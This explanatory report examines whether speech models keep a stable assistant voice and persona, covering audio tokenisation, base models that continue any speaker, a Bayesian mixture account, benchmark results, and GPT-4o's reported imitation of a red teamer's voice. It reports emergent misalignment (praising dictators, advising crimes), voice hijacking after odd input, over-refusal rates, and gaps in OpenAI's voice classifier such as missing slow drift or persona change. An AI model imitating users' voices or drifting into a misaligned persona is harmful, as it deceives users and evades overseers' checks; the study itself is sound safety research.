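# Assistant Identity in Speech Models Pretrained to Imitate Any Speaker

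## What a speech model is and what its assistant identity consists of

A speech language model predicts the next piece of audio, often with text alongside, so it can take in speech and answer in speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and several open-weight models can hold a conversation this way. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. The model first learns to predict recordings of a very large number of people. It then learns to talk as one assistant, with a particular voice and character.

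The first stage trains the model to continue a recording in whatever voice it contains, whether a child's or a newsreader's, while the second trains it to sound like the same assistant whoever is talking to it. It is unclear what happens to the model's ability to imitate other speakers after the second stage, and the answer may differ for the sound of the voice, the manner of speaking and the character.

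### How sound becomes tokens

A text language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A digital recording is a long series of numbers, often 24,000 per second, with nothing to mark where one speech sound stops and the next starts. A neural audio codec converts this series into tokens. Engineers first built these networks for compression. An encoder reduces a short slice of sound to a vector, a quantizer replaces the vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks, and a decoder turns the entries back into sound. The index of each entry is an audio token.

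*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes Mimi, the codec that the Paris laboratory Kyutai made for its speech model Moshi. Mimi produces 12.5 frames a second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. Each frame consists of eight codes, and each code identifies one of 2,048 codebook entries. A single code would be far too coarse, so Mimi uses residual vector quantization, in which the first entry approximates a vector and each later entry approximates the remaining error. Mimi keeps its first code separate from this chain. Kyutai trained that code to carry mainly phonetic content, and the other seven carry the acoustic detail. One second of speech takes 100 audio tokens, while the same words as text would take three or four. Five minutes of speech takes 30,000 audio tokens.

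Once sound is a sequence of tokens, a model can learn to predict it much as a text model predicts text. Moshi divides the work between two networks. A large one reads all the earlier frames and condenses them into a vector. A small one takes that vector and produces the codes of the next frame one by one, each depending on the codes already chosen for that frame. If V<sub>s,k</sub> is the k-th code of frame s, the model estimates

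P(V<sub>s,k</sub> | all codes of frames before s, and V<sub>s,1</sub>, …, V<sub>s,k−1</sub>)

and draws a code from that distribution. The decoder plays the finished frame, the frame joins the history, and the cycle repeats. Moshi also predicts a text token for its own speech ahead of the audio tokens in each frame, which Défossez and colleagues found to improve the language of what it says considerably.

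*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) distinguishes phonetic tokens, which hold mostly the spoken content and relatively little about the speaker, from codec tokens, which preserve the speaker's identity along with other acoustic detail. When a model generates codec tokens, it predicts the voice along with the words. Unless the developer adds a separate control, the voice stays the same from one frame to the next only because the training and the preceding frames make that voice the most likely continuation.

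### Three designs

The simplest way to build a talking assistant is to chain together a speech recogniser that transcribes the user, a text model that writes a reply, and a synthesiser that reads the reply aloud. Only text passes between the parts, so the synthesiser alone determines the voice and the text model alone determines the character. Arora and colleagues call the chain a strong baseline for many tasks, but the transcript omits the user's emotion and accent, and errors in one part carry over into the next. The delays also add up to several seconds, according to Défossez and colleagues, whereas people in conversation leave gaps of about 230 milliseconds on average.

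A single model can handle speech directly, without passing it through a transcript. Moshi works this way. It models the user's speech and its own as parallel streams, so it is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and it responds in about 200 milliseconds. But one network now produces the words, the manner and the voice together, and it predicts its own voice from a context that also contains the user's. The model therefore has to learn to separate things that the chain kept apart by construction.

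Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni takes a middle course, in which a part called the Thinker writes the words and another called the Talker speaks them. Unlike an ordinary synthesiser, the Talker receives the Thinker's internal states as well as its text, so some information about how the user spoke can still reach the voice. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a later version of this design, in which the Talker has its own system prompt for the characteristics of the voice and a short training stage fits it to the target speaker.

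### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining for speech usually means training a model to predict the next token in large amounts of unlabelled audio. Developers often start from a text model so that the speech model inherits its knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues whatever recording or text it receives. Hertz-dev, a base model for speech, continues speaking as whoever is in the recording. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, and preference optimisation, where it learns from judgments of which reply is better. Because recorded conversations with a good assistant are scarce, developers commonly write the dialogues as text and convert them to audio with a speech synthesiser.

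The second stage can be short compared with the first. Moshi's pretraining ran for a million steps, and its final phase ran for 30,000 steps on synthetic conversations with an assistant.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is less clear in speech than in text. Many speech models are built from a text model that has already been post-trained, and Arora and colleagues count that earlier work as part of the speech model's pretraining. A speech model may therefore have an assistant's character before it has a voice. The character and the voice can come from different training on different data, so there is no strong reason to expect them to be equally stable.

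### Voice, speaking style and persona

An assistant identity consists of a voice, a speaking style and a persona. The voice is what makes a speaker recognisable by sound, whatever the words. Speaking style is how someone says something, including the emotion, pace, volume and accent. Style can change without the voice changing, as when one person whispers and then shouts. Persona is the character that the words express, including its values and what it says it is.

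A persona can lapse in harmless ways. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A worse lapse occurs when developers fine-tune a well-behaved text model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), its answers to unrelated questions then include praise for dictators and advice to commit crimes. If this model were the middle link of a chain, the synthesiser, which receives only text, would read these answers out in the same agreeable voice as before, even though the persona had failed.

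An experiment on Qwen3-Omni shows the reverse. In *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, Chen (2026) gave the model two new voices, one from a Chinese speaker and one from an English speaker, using about 23 minutes of recordings for each. Chen fine-tuned only the speaking side of the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The Thinker, which writes the answers, was not changed. The model answered in the right voice when questions were typed in either language or spoken in Chinese. But when questions were spoken in English, answers that should have been in the English speaker's voice came out in a voice very like the Chinese speaker's, an error that would not appear in the transcripts.

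### Measuring whether a voice is the same

Researchers compare voices automatically with speaker verification models, networks built to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. Such a network turns a recording into a speaker embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers that represents the voice. It learns from recordings with speaker labels, in a way that places recordings of one person close together and those of different people further apart. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

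similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. What a lower value means depends on which network made the vectors, because training rewards ordering pairs correctly and does not tie any particular value to "same person". *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis, scored the same systems on the same test set with two verification models. The synthesiser F5-TTS got 0.66 with one and 0.958 with the other, and its lead over CLEAR's own system shrank from 0.07 to 0.008.

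The scores for real people vary just as much. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 for the same speaker and 0.09 for different speakers. *S2SCORE* (2026), which used another verification model and other recordings, reports 0.831 to 0.910 for matched speakers and 0.562 to 0.623 for unmatched ones. A score of 0.6 therefore suggests the same speaker on the first scale and different speakers on the second. The ranking of systems can also change with the embedding model. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) compared three synthesisers using four embedding models, and only two of the models consistently placed the same synthesiser furthest from its target voices.

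A similarity score has to be interpreted in light of the verification model that produced it, as Chen's result shows. With the altered Talker, the English voice's answers to spoken questions scored 0.81 against its own answers to typed ones, down from 0.995. On the scale of *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, 0.81 would be an unusually close match. Under Chen's verification model, however, it indicates a change of speaker, because real recordings of one person scored between 0.953 and 0.970, and the answers to spoken questions scored 0.97 against the Chinese speaker. In the unmodified model, the preset voice, which the developer chose and trained the model to use, scored nearly the same for spoken questions (0.994) and typed ones (0.993).

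Speech models only partly predict whether human listeners will hear two recordings as the same person. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard two recordings and decided whether one person had made both. When one recording was real and the other was a synthetic clone of the same speaker, 41% of the responses were "different people". The figure was about 31% when both were real recordings of one speaker made on different occasions. Of the eleven speech models they tested, the best accounted for 61% of the variation in listeners' judgments that any model could explain. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained speaker models under 35 conditions and found almost no correlation (0.07) between verification error and agreement with human ratings of similarity.

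A large drop in speaker similarity, measured against a baseline from the same verification model, is fairly good evidence that the voice has changed, though a small drop may be inaudible. The score is intended not to depend on style or words, so those need separate tests.

### Two hypotheses and four tests

One view is that post-training gives the model a stable identity. The replies in post-training are in the assistant's voice whatever the user sounds like or asks, so the model may learn that its side of the conversation has this voice and character. Further training might also gradually remove its ability to speak as anyone else. The unmodified Qwen3-Omni in Chen's experiment fits this view, although 20 spoken questions are not a demanding test.

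The other view is that post-training sets a default speaker. The model still predicts arbitrary speakers, in effect as a weighted mixture, and post-training has made one of them by far the most probable without removing the rest. The best-developed argument close to this view is about text models. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, and it does not imply that the Assistant is easy to displace, since a well-refined character could be very stable.

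There is some direct evidence that other characters survive post-training in text models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model that had already been through post-training. Adding these directions without further training produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at the highest strength. Removing them throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut such answers from 27.7% to zero. The misaligned character was therefore available before the harmful fine-tuning. But ordinary users cannot add directions to a model's internal activity, so the experiment does not show how easily conversation alone can move a model away from its default character. This may happen more easily in speech than in text, because the context of a spoken conversation contains a live sample of somebody else's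 voice.

Each view could be right about a different part of the identity. For example, the voice might be fixed while the persona is pliable. The views are also hard to tell apart when the model is working normally, because a strong default looks the same as a stable identity. Four tests can help distinguish them.

1. Does the identity hold in ordinary talk? Both views predict that it mostly will, so success settles little. Frequent failure would be hard to square with a stable identity.
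2. Does it hold under odd input, such as noise, long silences or an unexpected language? Post-training has probably covered such input thinly. If the assistant is only a default, lapses should cluster here, and they should lean towards whatever speaker or character the input suggests.
3. Does it hold over long conversations? Moshi trained on stretches of about four minutes at most, and anything longer is extrapolation. Drift, a move away from the intended voice, style or persona during use, may be gradual and so escape a test of single answers. The risk seems greatest where the voice comes from a voice prompt, a short recording placed in the context, which the conversation may eventually outgrow.
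4. Does it survive slight further training? Enough training can change almost anything, so what counts is how little it takes and what appears in the assistant's place. For text models, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift of the Assistant towards another character from a loss of the model's general ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. A clean switch to another speaker would suit the default view better than a blurred voice would. Chen's altered model did make a clean switch, but to a voice that the same fine-tuning had just taught it, which is weak evidence about the many speakers of pretraining.

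## Hertz-dev and other base models that continue whoever is speaking

Standard Intelligence, a four-person company in San Francisco, released Hertz-dev in 2024 as a base model for conversational speech. It has 8.5 billion parameters and works only with audio. According to its model card, *Hertz-dev*, the company trained it on 20 million hours of audio, without instruction tuning or training on human preferences. Since nobody trained it to be an assistant, any voice it uses has to come from the recording it receives or from its training data as a whole.

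Standard Intelligence's announcement, *An Open Base Model for Conversational Speech*, explains Hertz-dev's design. A codec turns each 125 milliseconds of sound into a vector of 32 numbers. The model's first 32 layers predict a 15-bit code, designed to hold mainly phonetic content, for the next vector. The last eight layers predict the vector from that code and the preceding sound, and presumably add most of what makes a voice recognisable. The model can take in about four and a half minutes of audio. After a further training stage, it can also continue a conversation on two channels, one per speaker. That stage taught the model a format rather than a character, so it still seems fair to call Hertz-dev a base model.

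Standard Intelligence says little about how hertz-dev responds to a prompt in a particular voice. The company recommends starting from a recorded prompt, which the model completes, and its sample of a live conversation includes nine seconds of prompt. It claims that a base model predicts the distribution of its training data, whereas heavy tuning with reinforcement learning collapses that distribution. This implies that the model should continue a few seconds of one person talking in the same voice, because recordings seldom change speaker in the middle of a sentence. Standard Intelligence published sample recordings, but neither document includes a measurement of how often the voice stays the same.

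Newer base models have learned from far more audio than Hertz-dev. Xiaomi trained the base model in *MiMo-Audio* (2025) on more than 100 million hours of speech, starting from a text model. Given a short prompt, it continues with the same speaker, rhythm and background sound. Xiaomi's demonstrations include dialect, singing and a two-person debate in which the model continues both voices, each with consistent views. A base model therefore continues the recording as a whole, and if the recording is a conversation, the continuation will probably change speakers at the end of a turn.

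### AudioLM's test with three-second prompts

The measurement missing for Hertz-dev exists for an older Google model, *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022). AudioLM was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts. It first predicts phonetic tokens (called "semantic" in the paper), then the acoustic tokens of a codec. To continue a recording, it is given both kinds of token from that recording.

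The team cut three-second prompts from recordings of speakers who were not in AudioLM's training data, and generated three seven-second continuations of each. A separate classifier, trained to recognise 291 speakers including these, identified the prompt's speaker from the continuation alone 92.6% of the time.

In a second condition, AudioLM received the semantic tokens of a real recording but none of its acoustic tokens. It produced nearly the same words, but the classifier picked the original speaker only 3.2% of the time, against about 0.3% by chance. Nearly all the information about the voice had therefore come from three seconds of acoustic tokens. The team also generated sound repeatedly from the same semantic tokens. Listening to the results, without a formal measurement, they judged that the speakers and recording conditions varied widely, while rhythm and intonation varied only slightly.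 If they are right, the voice and part of the speaking style are encoded in different tokens, and one could change without the other.

The team also asked ten people to judge whether ten-second clips were real speech or continuations by AudioLM. The listeners were right 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

This is good evidence that a base model can pick up a stranger's voice from a short sample, but the conditions were favourable. The classifier had to choose among 291 people, so a continuation could drift somewhat towards a generic voice and still match the right person. The continuations were also only seven seconds long. The training data were mostly audiobooks, usually read by one person throughout, so AudioLM had few examples of a voice changing.

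The result also depends on tokens that carry the voice. TWIST and SpiritLM, two other speech models, predict phonetic tokens. According to *Flow-SLM* (2025), they do not preserve the voice in the prompt unless the synthesiser that turns their tokens into sound receives separate information about the speaker.

### Why next-token prediction keeps the speaker

During pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding ones. This depends on who is talking, since a child and an old man produce different acoustic codes for the same vowel. A model predicts better if it uses the preceding tokens to narrow down who is speaking, so training favours doing this even without speaker labels.

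*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the same argument about writers and illustrates it with a toy experiment. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents by three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both. A small network trained on the documents, without author labels, then produced its own. Of these, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third. The network's documents did not express a single set of beliefs overall, but the network tended to stay with one type of author within each document. A simple classifier could recover the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

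An idealised version of this behaviour is a mixture over speakers:

p(next | past) = Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s | past) · p(next | s, past)

Here s ranges over all possible speakers, p(s | past) is the probability that s is talking given the audio so far, and p(next | s, past) is the probability of the next frame if s is talking. The formula follows from the rules of probability, but applying it to a trained network assumes that the network behaves roughly as if it computed the sum.

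Bayes' rule determines how the weights on the speakers change. For any two speakers, the odds after a new frame equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the frame's probabilities under the two speakers. Post-training would affect these odds mainly by changing the prior odds, which are the odds before the model has received any audio.

Suppose that post-training has made the assistant's voice 10,000 times as probable as some other voice, and that each 80-millisecond frame of evidence doubles the odds of the other voice. After n frames, the odds in favour of the assistant are 10,000 / 2<sup>n</sup>. After 7 frames, or about half a second, the other voice still has a probability of only 1.3%. The assistant is slightly ahead after 13 frames, at 10,000 to 8,192, and behind after 14 frames, or about 1.1 seconds, at 10,000 to 16,384. After 20 frames, the other voice has a probability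 of 99%.

Under these assumptions, a strong default can give way quickly. Extra training delays this only a little, because the prior counts only once, while the evidence multiplies with each frame. If post-training made the assistant's voice a million times as probable instead of 10,000 times, the reversal would come at frame 20 instead of frame 14, about half a second later.

The source of the frames matters as much as their number. If the model receives no outside audio and samples only from its own predictions, the mixture behaves as though it had drawn one speaker at the start and kept it. With the odds above, it would settle on the other voice about once in 10,000 conversations. Each frame it produces in the assistant's voice is further evidence for that voice. On this account, the risk comes from audio the model did not generate, such as the user's speech, and from occasional bad samples.

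### What the idealisation leaves out

The doubling in the example is an assumption, and the real rate is probably not constant. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the tenth frame of a vowel reveals less about the speaker than the first. Experiments on text models also point to diminishing returns. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probability that the next answer would fit it too. The probability changed slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off, as the mixture predicts. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If the evidence in the worked example grew with the square root of the number of frames, the reversal would take 177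 frames, or about 14 seconds.

The formula also treats everything in the context as evidence about who speaks next. A full-duplex model receives the user and itself on separate streams, and it can learn that the user's stream is not evidence about its own voice. In that case, even an hour of the user talking might not change the probabilities of who speaks next on the model's stream. Whether the model keeps this separation under unusual input would need to be tested. Post-training might also damage the model's ability to produce other voices, so that p(next | s, past) becomes a poor imitation of s. If a speaker's prior were exactly zero, no evidence could raise that speaker's probability, although ordinary training is unlikely to push any probability to zero.

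Finally, voices vary continuously, and a network does not store a list of people. It could move gradually between two voices or blend them, whereas the formula has it draw each frame from one speaker or another. There is still little direct evidence that networks shift weight between speakers as the formula describes. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured the improbability of passages written in a role under a text model whose prompt mentioned only a helpful assistant. The average improbability fell as the passage went on, towards its level under the role's own prompt. A shift of weight from the Assistant to the role would produce this fall, but the paper calls the Bayesian interpretation speculative.

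### How well speech models detect a change of voice

If a speech model has learned that voices persist, it should give a lower probability to a recording in which the voice suddenly changes. *Salmon* (Maimon, Roth and Adi, 2024) is a benchmark that tests this with pairs of recordings about six seconds long. In the speaker test, one recording is genuine, and the other switches partway through to a second person saying the rest of the same sentence. The gender test is the same, except that the second person is always of a different gender. For the room test, the benchmark processes one speaker's recording to sound as if it was made in a single room, or in two rooms with a switch halfway. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives a higher likelihood to the recording without the switch, so guessing scores 50%. A system that transcribes the audio and then scores the text gets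 52.2% on the speaker test, as expected when both transcripts are the same.

Rohanian and Krauthammer (2025), in *Optimizing Speech Language Models for Acoustic Consistency*, used the benchmark to compare three of their own models. They trained two on speech only (0.7 and 1.0 billion parameters) and the third (also 1.0 billion) on sequences that alternated between speech and text. All three used the same codec and transformer body; the 0.7-billion model was smaller only because it had a smaller text vocabulary. The training data were about 77,000 hours of speech, mostly audiobooks. The table gives the models' scores alongside those of the expressive version of SpiritLM, which also mixes speech and text, and of the human listeners Maimon and colleagues tested.

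| Model | Speaker | Gender | Room | Sentiment | Background, same kind of noise | Background, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only, 0.7B | 90.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Speech only, 1.0B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| Speech and text, 1.0B | 83.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| SpiritLM Expressive, 7B | 81.0 | 85.0 | 55.5 | 73.5 | 55.0 | 64.0 |
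| Human listeners | 91.5 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 83.1 | 88.7 |

On speaker changes, the speech-only models score within about two points of the listeners, although the listeners judged only 20 samples per test. Two extra training objectives, which train the model to plan coarse structure before fine detail, partly explain this result. Without them, the smaller model's speaker score fell from 90.8 to 83.5. Size does not explain the result, since SpiritLM is about ten times as large as the smallest model.

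The 1.0-billion model scored 6.5 points lower on each of speaker, gender and room when text was mixed into its training data. Rohanian and Krauthammer describe a drop of five to nine points on every factor, but in their own results one background score fell by three points and the other rose by three. They attribute the loss to the training mix because the codec and the decoding were the same. Text replaced 35 to 55% of each utterance in the mixed sequences, so the model had less continuous audio from which to learn that voices persist. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The mixed model was better than the speech-only model of the same size at telling real words from invented ones (73.7% against 67.0%).

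Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) later supported this finding with a different kind of test. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, they trained matched models with and without an internal text stream like Moshi's, had each model continue three-second prompts, and measured speaker similarity between prompt and continuation. The speech-only model preserved the speaker's voice better in all nine combinations of training data and prompts. On varied recordings from the internet, for example, it scored 0.47, against 0.41 for the model with a text stream. Increasing the models from 456 million to 1.16 billion parameters did not close the gap. Chou and colleagues suggest that the text objective competes with the acoustic ones for the model's capacity.

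Adding text does not always have this effect. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, added text to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found its overall SALMon score almost unchanged, at 70.4 against 70.1. They alternated whole utterances with their transcripts, which leaves each stretch of audio intact, and this may be why the score did not fall. The overall score could also hide a small loss in speaker consistency. Text seems to make a model worse at keeping the same voice in some training recipes, and designers of assistants accept that risk because text greatly improves what the model says.

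SALMon measures whether a model assigns a low probability to a change in someone else's recording, not whether the model keeps the same voice when it generates speech. TWIST, for instance, scores about 70% on speaker changes, although Maimon and colleagues note that its synthesiser may have only one voice. A model may also be able to detect the spliced recordings from small discontinuities at the join. The generation tests by Borsos and colleagues and by Chou and colleagues avoid both problems, so the evidence that base models keep a voice does not come from SALMon alone.

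### What a steady voice can show about an assistant

A base model already tends to keep the voice it starts with, so pretraining may explain much of why an assistant sounds the same throughout a conversation. A steady voice is not by itself evidence of a self, or even of a stable assistant identity, meaning a voice that resists displacement.

Base models differ from assistants more clearly across conversations than within one. Without a prompt, AudioLM produces a different speaker with each sample. An assistant that begins every conversation in the same voice, with no recording of that voice in its context, must have acquired its preference for that voice in post-training, though the preference may be only a strong default.

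A model's behaviour after it slips out of the assistant's voice is more informative. A model that acts as a mixture of speakers tends to stay in the new voice, since each new frame adds evidence for that speaker. If an assistant returns to its own voice without outside correction, something other than continuation is maintaining it. That could be a lasting effect of post-training or a component that supplies the voice at every step.

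## GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice, and the safeguards since

The best-known case of an assistant speaking in a voice other than its own involves GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), OpenAI's safety report, says that in rare cases during testing the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In the one recording OpenAI published, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like that of the red teamer, a tester looking for faults before release.

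More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of GPT-4o between March and June 2024. OpenAI does not say which version produced the recording, so it may come from an early one with little safety training. But the problem outlasted the early versions, as OpenAI writes in the same report that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model".

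GPT-4o processes text, audio and images in a single network, which had already been post-trained when it imitated a user's voice. Base models such as AudioLM are trained to continue audio, so they are working as intended when they pick up a stranger's voice from a few seconds of it. GPT-4o could still do this after post-training, which is good evidence against one form of the stable-identity view, in which further training removes the ability to speak as anyone else. It is much weaker evidence about how firmly GPT-4o kept to its default voice, because OpenAI gives no rate more specific than "rare".

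### How OpenAI set the assistant's voice

OpenAI made a small set of preset voices with voice actors. It put a sample of the chosen voice in the system message, which comes before the conversation in the model's context. In all the audio data for post-training, the replies that GPT-4o learned to produce used the voice in that sample. Post-training therefore taught GPT-4o to treat the sample as a voice prompt. Some open models also set the voice through the context, such as PersonaPlex, which takes both its voice and its role from a prompt.

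This method depends on the model's ability to copy a voice from a short recording. OpenAI considers that ability a risk because fraudsters could use it to impersonate people, but mentions Advanced Voice Mode as a harmless use. The product relied on the same ability involved in the test failures. GPT-4o was at least partly copying a sample in its context when it spoke in a preset voice, and was probably copying from a different part of the context when it spoke in a red teamer's voice.

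Post-training therefore has to teach the model to copy the voice sample in the system message and to answer the user's speech without imitating it. A long conversation contains far more of the user's speech than of the sample, but it also contains the model's replies in the preset voice, so the amount of audio does not clearly favour either voice.

It is unclear what GPT-4o learned from this training. It may have learned a general rule to speak like whatever sample the system message contains, in which case the context would determine its voice, much as in a base model. Or it may have learned the few preset voices and use the sample only as a label for which one to produce, which would be closer to having voices of its own. A simple test would be to put a sample of an unfamiliar voice in the system message and see whether the model copies it or uses a preset. OpenAI has not published such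 an experiment for GPT-4o.

### Did the model predict the user's next turn?

The usual explanation of the incident comes from outside OpenAI. In *Proposed explanation for GPT-4o copying user's voice*, a post on the company's community forum, a user relays a suggestion several people had made online. In role-play, old GPT models sometimes continued by writing the user's next message, and the suggestion is that GPT-4o did the same in audio.

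OpenAI has not published the format of GPT-4o's conversations, but the way text models work suggests a rough explanation for the imitation. The model would receive a conversation as one long sequence of alternating user and assistant turns. Post-training teaches the model to produce a marker at the end of its own turn, and the software then stops it and waits for the user. If the marker fails to appear, the model goes on predicting, and the most probable thing after an assistant's turn is a turn by the user. A text model would then write something the user might have said, while a model that predicts audio tokens would generate it as speech in the user's voice.

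The forum post presents the idea as a hypothesis, which OpenAI neither confirms nor rejects in its report. In a footnote, OpenAI gives its own partial explanation, linking some instances to short, often inaudible messages from the user. These typically occur when there is a lot of background noise, as in a car, or when the user coughs. OpenAI adds that spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and that those turns are more often cut off or malformed.

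This footnote gives the next-turn explanation some support. If the user's last turn is nearly empty, the sequence looks like a conversation in which the user is still about to speak, so a model that predicts recordings should produce the user's speech next. The main rival explanation is that GPT-4o was still giving the assistant's answer but in the wrong speaker's voice. If so, long, clear speech from the user would be a more likely trigger than a cough, because it contains more evidence about the voice. But OpenAI reports only "some instances", without counts, and malformed input might disturb a model in other ways.

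The model's words would be better evidence. The next-turn explanation would be more likely if the model said things that only the user had reason to say, and less likely if it gave an ordinary assistant's answer in the user's voice. "No!" on its own could come from either party, and it is unclear from OpenAI's caption whose sentence the model then continued.

The caption suggests that the voice changed after the "No!", within one stretch of output. In the simplest version of the next-turn explanation, the voice changes at the start of a new turn, but the output would sound much the same if "No!" were the model's whole turn and a new turn followed.

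Someone with access to the model could test the two explanations by experiment. If the next-turn explanation is right, cutting users' turns short should make the imitation more frequent. Another experiment would replace the user's speech with typed text. A model that had only taken the voice from the wrong speaker would then have no user's voice to copy and should keep the preset one. A model that had continued into the user's turn should still do so, in a voice it made up.

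If GPT-4o was predicting the user's next turn, it had briefly stopped producing the assistant at all, so its persona lapsed along with its voice. This would fit the view that the assistant is one of many speakers the model can predict. If GPT-4o instead took the voice from the wrong speaker, the persona held and only the voice failed. The next-turn explanation seems slightly more likely on present evidence. Either way, the default view predicts lapses into the user's voice after odd input like noise or near-empty turns.

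### The output classifier

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to keep the preset voice and also built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset as it generates speech. If the voices do not match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

OpenAI reports that in English the classifier has a precision of 0.96 (the share of its alarms that are correct) and a recall of 1.0 (the share of real departures from the voice that set off an alarm). In other languages, the figures are 0.95 and 1.0. The classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation in OpenAI's internal tests. The tests included speech in the other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt, and various human recordings.

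A perfect catch rate is good news for users, but it says nothing about the stability of the model's own voice. Leaving aside the instant before a block takes effect, the chance that a user hears a wrong voice is

P(wrong voice reaches the user) = P(model leaves the preset voice) × (1 − recall)

A classifier with a recall of 1 catches every departure from the model's voice, however often the model departs from it. Recall could be perfect for a model that left its voice once in 100,000 conversations or for one that did so in every tenth conversation. Users of the second model would notice only that their calls kept ending. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-4o leaves its voice.

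The recall figure is also less certain than it looks, because a classifier that catches all n test clips could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. For 300 clips, that is 1%. OpenAI does not give the number of clips or define a meaningful deviation, so a slow drift that keeps the voice recognisable might not count as one. The classifier also checks only who seems to be speaking, so it would miss a change of persona in the preset voice.

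Precision depends on the share of deviations in the test set. If the set had 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal conversations, catching every deviation with a precision of 0.96 would mean about 42 false alarms, or 4.2% of the normal conversations. If real users met one deviation in 10,000 conversations, the same classifier would end about 417 normal conversations for each real imitation it stopped. That error rate would be intolerable in a product, so the real test set was probably made up differently. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how often the safeguard interrupts people wrongly.

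OpenAI concedes that the safeguard disconnects more non-English conversations than necessary. The drop in precision from 0.96 in English to 0.95 in other languages seems too small to explain this. But the 0.95 figure covers roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages together, and OpenAI notes that performance differs between them, so precision may be considerably lower for some.

In *GPT-4o System Card*, a blog post published on the day of the report, the software developer Willison (2024) called the imitation a bug that was "now fixed". He also said that the underlying model could evidently produce almost any voice and that OpenAI had restricted this ability. The second description is more accurate, because OpenAI had made the fault unlikely to reach users but had not removed it from the model.

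The classifier also makes the fault harder to study from outside. If it works as OpenAI says, ordinary users will almost never hear GPT-4o imitate them, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence that the model has stopped imitating users. Users also can't find out whether the model would return to its own voice unaided, because the system ends the conversation first.

### Refusals in text and in speech

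The evidence about GPT-4o's persona is more favourable. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests in text, and wanted to know whether it would also refuse them in speech. A chain of separate models almost certainly would, because a text model writes every answer. But GPT-4o uses the same network to produce audio directly, so it could in principle have learned one character for writing and another for talking.

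OpenAI converted the prompts from its existing text evaluations to audio with a speech synthesiser, then scored transcripts of the spoken answers with the classifier it used for text. It reports the share of answers that are not unsafe and the share of harmless requests that the model does not wrongly refuse. The headline figures differ between the PDF and web versions of the report, but the PDF's appendix agrees with the web version.

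| Measure | Source of the figures | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | PDF, main text | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not unsafe | PDF appendix and web page | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Not over-refusing | PDF, main text | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Not over-refusing | PDF appendix and web page | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, but it makes little difference to the comparison, since text and audio scores are within two points of each other in every row. OpenAI concludes that its post-training for text carried over to audio. The similar scores are reasonable evidence that the assistant kept its values in speech, or at least the ones that govern refusals.

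However, some of the agreement may come from safety training that OpenAI gave the audio model directly, rather than from transfer. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices, for instance, and used some of the red teamers' findings to generate further training data. Refusing harmful requests is also only a small part of a persona, and the scores do not measure whether the spoken assistant describes itself the same way as the written one or has the same manners.

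The persona also seems to have changed little with the user's voice. OpenAI generated user speech from 27 voice samples of people from many countries, and from three of its preset voices, while GPT-4o answered in a fixed voice, Shimmer. OpenAI found no difference in how consistently the model followed its rules or refused. But the user speech was synthetic and all in English, and OpenAI scored only the words of the replies, so a reply in the wrong voice would have counted as a success if its content was right.

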